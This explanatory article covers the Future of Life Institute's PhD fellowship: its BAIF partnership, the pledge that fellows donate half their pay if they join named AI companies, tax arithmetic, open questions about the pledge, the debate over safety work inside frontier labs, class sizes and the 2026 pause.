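FLI's most recent round closed on 21 November 2025 and produced three fellows. By then FLI was running the fellowship with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF). It also asked fellows to pledge to give away half their pay if they soon went to work for certain AI companies. By mid-August 2026 FLI had announced that it would not hold a round that autumn.

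### The Beneficial AI Foundation

BAIF is a small non-profit that works on the formal verification of software. It has advertised for a researcher to work on this with FLI's Max Tegmark. Their idea is that AI would write ordinary code that does what a neural network has learned to do, along with a proof that the code is correct. People would then not have to rely on a network whose workings nobody fully understands. FLI's list of qualifying research also includes verification, but fellows could work on other subjects.

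BAIF filed a tax return for 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of US non-profits. It used a short form open only to organisations with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. BAIF therefore cannot have received much of the money FLI gave to other charities that year.

The partnership had begun by autumn 2025, when ResearchConnect named BAIF in its notice of the round. FLI's fellowship page doesn't give a start date or describe BAIF's role. BAIF may pay part of the cost, help choose the fellows, or both.

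### What fellows had to promise

The pledge has two parts. In the first, fellows confirm that they know FLI's view of moving from a Buterin Fellowship to a company that is racing to build AGI or ASI and is "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI far better at it than any person. FLI considers such a move "a net negative for humanity", even if the fellow joins a safety team. Fellows do not have to agree with this view.

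In the second part of the pledge, fellows who take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship agree to donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options. They and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) must agree on the charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of these companies.

FLI probably introduced the pledge for the 2025 round. The wording cannot be older than July 2023, when Elon Musk announced xAI, and it was on the fellowship page by 13 August 2026. ResearchConnect and Oregon State University did not mention the pledge when they advertised the 2025 round, but their notices were short and could easily have omitted a condition that applied only to winners. FLI wrote that anyone awarded a fellowship "will need to confirm" the pledge, which suggests that it still had awards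 to make. There was no round in 2026, so these were most likely the 2025 awards.

The same pledge applies to postdoctoral researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. It does not appear on FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page. That award funds research on reducing the risks of AI competition between the two countries. It had the same deadline in 2025 and offers the same money, but FLI does not list BAIF as a partner. The University of Vienna once advertised it as a Vitalik Buterin fellowship, a name FLI's page no longer uses.

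The omission is odd if the purpose is to avoid conflicts of interest. A student who writes about how governments should regulate OpenAI while hoping to join its policy team has at least as direct a conflict as one who studies interpretability. FLI may have been thinking mainly of technical researchers because AI companies hire so many of them.

### What the pledge would cost

Suppose a single American fellow joins one of the five companies on a salary of $300,000 and receives shares worth $400,000 in equal parts over four years. Their gross compensation is $400,000 a year, so they owe $200,000 a year, or about $16,700 a month.

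A US tax deduction offsets part of this. Under the 2026 rules, someone who gives cash to a public charity can deduct the part of the gift that exceeds 0.5 per cent of their adjusted gross income. Here the deduction is $198,000, which replaces the standard deduction of $16,100. The table leaves out state taxes and any other income or deductions the fellow may have.

| One year, 2026 tax rules | No donation | Half of gross pay donated |
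|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $200,000 |
| Federal income tax | $103,134 | $41,096 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | $19,039 | $19,039 |
| What the fellow keeps | $277,827 | $139,865 |

The donation cuts the tax bill by $62,038, so giving away $200,000 costs the fellow $137,962, almost exactly half of what they would otherwise have kept.

This result depends on the choice of charity. US law limits the deduction for cash gifts to public charities to 60 per cent of adjusted gross income, so a donation of half is under the limit. For most private foundations the limit is 30 per cent, or $120,000 here. The fellow could carry the excess forward for up to five years, but could use little of it while donating as much every year.

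Shares cause more trouble than salary because employees of a private company may be unable to sell them when they receive them. A fellow who had to pay tax on $100,000 of unsaleable shares and make the whole donation in cash would have $39,865 left to live on that year, about the same as FLI's PhD stipend. Many private companies avoid the tax problem by delaying the transfer of shares until employees can sell them. The fellow could also donate half of the shares instead of cash, if FLI and the charity agreed.

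FLI does not specify when to value the stock either. Fore (2026), in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings expected to create many new millionaires. If the $400,000 grant tripled in value before the fellow could sell any of it, half of the shares would be worth $200,000 at the original price and $600,000 at the new one.

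### What FLI left open

The pledge does not say when the donations end. Suppose a fellow finishes at the end of June 2031, joins OpenAI 18 months later, on 1 January 2033, and stays for four years. On the pay above, they would owe $100,000 if the obligation ends two years after the fellowship, and $800,000 if it lasts as long as the job. The literal wording favours the second reading, because the two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job, not to how long they donate. But a fellow who finished at the same time and took the same job in July 2033 would owe nothing, and FLI probably did not intend a six-month delay to make such a large difference.

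The pledge also may not cover internships at AI companies, which computer science PhD students often do over a summer. A fellow would start the internship before completing the fellowship, so it may fall outside the two years "of completing" it, although FLI's concern about financial conflicts applies to interns too. The same wording may also exempt a fellow who drops out of the PhD to join a company and so never completes the fellowship.

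FLI published no procedure for enforcing the pledge. The published text does not require fellows to report their jobs or show their payslips, and FLI has no payments left to withhold once the fellowship ends. FLI could sue, and a US court might treat the fellowship money as given in exchange for the promise, which would help FLI's case. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, and a fellow could argue that losing half their pay has that effect. In practice, FLI probably relies on fellows' consciences and reputations.

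People who won the award before the pledge existed are presumably not bound by it, since they never agreed to it. FLI could have made it a condition of continuing to fund them, but there is no sign of this in the published terms.

It is also unclear who decides that a company no longer fits the description. FLI defines the companies by their behaviour and then names five of them. If one of the five changed its policy, a fellow who then joined it could argue that the pledge no longer applied, but FLI could reply that the company was still named. FLI publishes its own comparison of AI companies, the AI Safety Index, but did not tie the pledge to it.

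This could lead to a dispute over a company such as Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A fellow who joined Anthropic the following month could reasonably argue that it was now pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI might reply that Amodei opposes a general pause, or that one essay by a chief executive is not the same as lobbying by the company. Under a strict reading, the fellow would need to win only this argument, because FLI's definition covers only companies that are both racing and not pushing for regulation.

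### Whether safety researchers should avoid these companies

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Such a conflict can arise long before a researcher changes jobs. A student on $40,000 a year who hopes to earn ten times as much at an AI company has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the company, or to choose problems that its staff find useful. The pledge weakens this incentive by halving the reward, but the fellow in the example would still keep about $140,000 after tax. Companies can also influence academics by giving them computing time or early access to models.

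FLI's second claim, that such a move does net harm even on a safety team, is more contentious. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, made a similar case to people already inside the companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned of motivated reasoning, saying that for years he had believed "what I needed to believe" to continue research that now seemed dangerous.

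Some former employees agree about the race. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind does them too much harm. Benton was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon had announced that they were leaving Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Coxon described those who stayed as close to resigned to the race and trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

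These accounts come from people who left, so they are not a fair sample of what safety researchers think. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit from the companies.

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. That access matters a great deal for some of the research FLI wants. For example, finding out whether a company's newest model deceives its overseers may require examining the model's internal activity, which the company can refuse to show outsiders. People on the inside can also change how a company trains a model before release and warn the public about what they have seen. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation. It is hard to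 imagine a researcher who had never worked at Anthropic having the same effect.

The effect of a fellow turning down the job depends largely on whether the company would hire somebody equally good instead. If it would, the refusal neither slows the race nor makes the company's models less safe. It mainly frees the fellow to do independent work. If good safety researchers are scarce, the refusal hurts the company's safety team more, but the company may also find it harder to release models that need safety work first. FLI's page gives the conclusion but none of this reasoning.

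The donation could make up for some of the harm that FLI expects if it went to safety research outside the companies. Half of the pay in the example would cover two postdoctoral stipends and one PhD stipend every year at FLI's own rates. But FLI requires only that both sides accept the charity, and AI workers have other causes in mind. The $40 million in the title of Fore's article, for example, was for farm animal welfare.

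The pledge makes more sense as a way to reduce conflicts of interest than as a response to something FLI believes is bad for humanity. Students also have to judge the companies years in advance. A fellow who started in autumn 2026 and took five years to finish would be bound until 2033. By then, the five companies may have very different policies, or some may no longer exist.

### The fellows in each round

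For almost every fellow, FLI's fellowship page gives a university but no later employer, so it does not show how many earlier fellows went to work for one of the five companies. FLI praises its fellows for "joining leading institutions" but does not name the institutions.

The Future of Life Institute's page is more useful for finding the size of each class, although the institute has revised it. The table compares the list in an older copy of the page, from 13 August 2026, with the list on 18 October.

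| Deadline | Class | Fellows listed in August 2026 | Fellows listed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | 2022 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 November 2022 | 2023 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 November 2023 | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn 2024, exact date unclear | 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 November 2025 | 2026 | None yet | 3 |
| Total | | 15 | 17 |

Two of the three people in the Class of 2026 were new to the list: Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart at Oxford. The third, Yawen Duan, was first listed in the Class of 2023 at Cambridge, but FLI later moved the entry to the Class of 2026 at Oxford. Duan may have put off the first award, given it up and won another, or started a different doctorate. If this was a new award, Duan would presumably have had to accept the pledge, unlike the rest of the Class of 2023.

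The classes became much smaller after the first round. Even if the awards shared with Open Philanthropy count as halves, the first class was about twice the size of any later one. FLI has not published a reason, and without application numbers for each round it is impossible to tell whether fewer good candidates applied or FLI chose to fund fewer of them. The pledge did not visibly shrink the Class of 2026. But the numbers are so small that one or two people turning FLI down because of the pledge would change that conclusion, and FLI does not list people who decline.

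### The pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) will not accept applications in autumn 2026. Its notice says it is pausing "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction" and has no timeline to share. It advises prospective applicants to plan accordingly and to subscribe to its newsletter for news of this and other grants. The same notice appears above all three programmes on FLI's *Fellowships* page, so the pause also covers the postdoctoral and US-China awards.

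The notice was up by 13 August, about three months before the usual PhD deadline, and FLI had not changed it by 25 November. FLI gives no reason for the pause. It may lack money, or doubt that a five-year PhD is still a good investment when AI is advancing so quickly, but these are guesses. In early December FLI's home page listed four recent projects, all communications or policy work, including the AI Safety Index and a meeting in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. That fits a shift towards public campaigning, but FLI has combined campaigning with grants since before the fellowship began.

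FLI also does not mention current fellows in the notice. The pause applies to new applications, and FLI promised five years of tuition and fees in its published terms, so the Class of 2026 should have funding until about 2031 if they remain eligible. Funding beyond the fifth year is less certain, because FLI described extensions only as possible.

The pause could put students who hoped to apply in autumn 2026 at a disadvantage even if the fellowship returns. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 with funding from a department or an advisor would later apply as a current student and, unless FLI changes its rules, would have to pass its extra test on existing funding.
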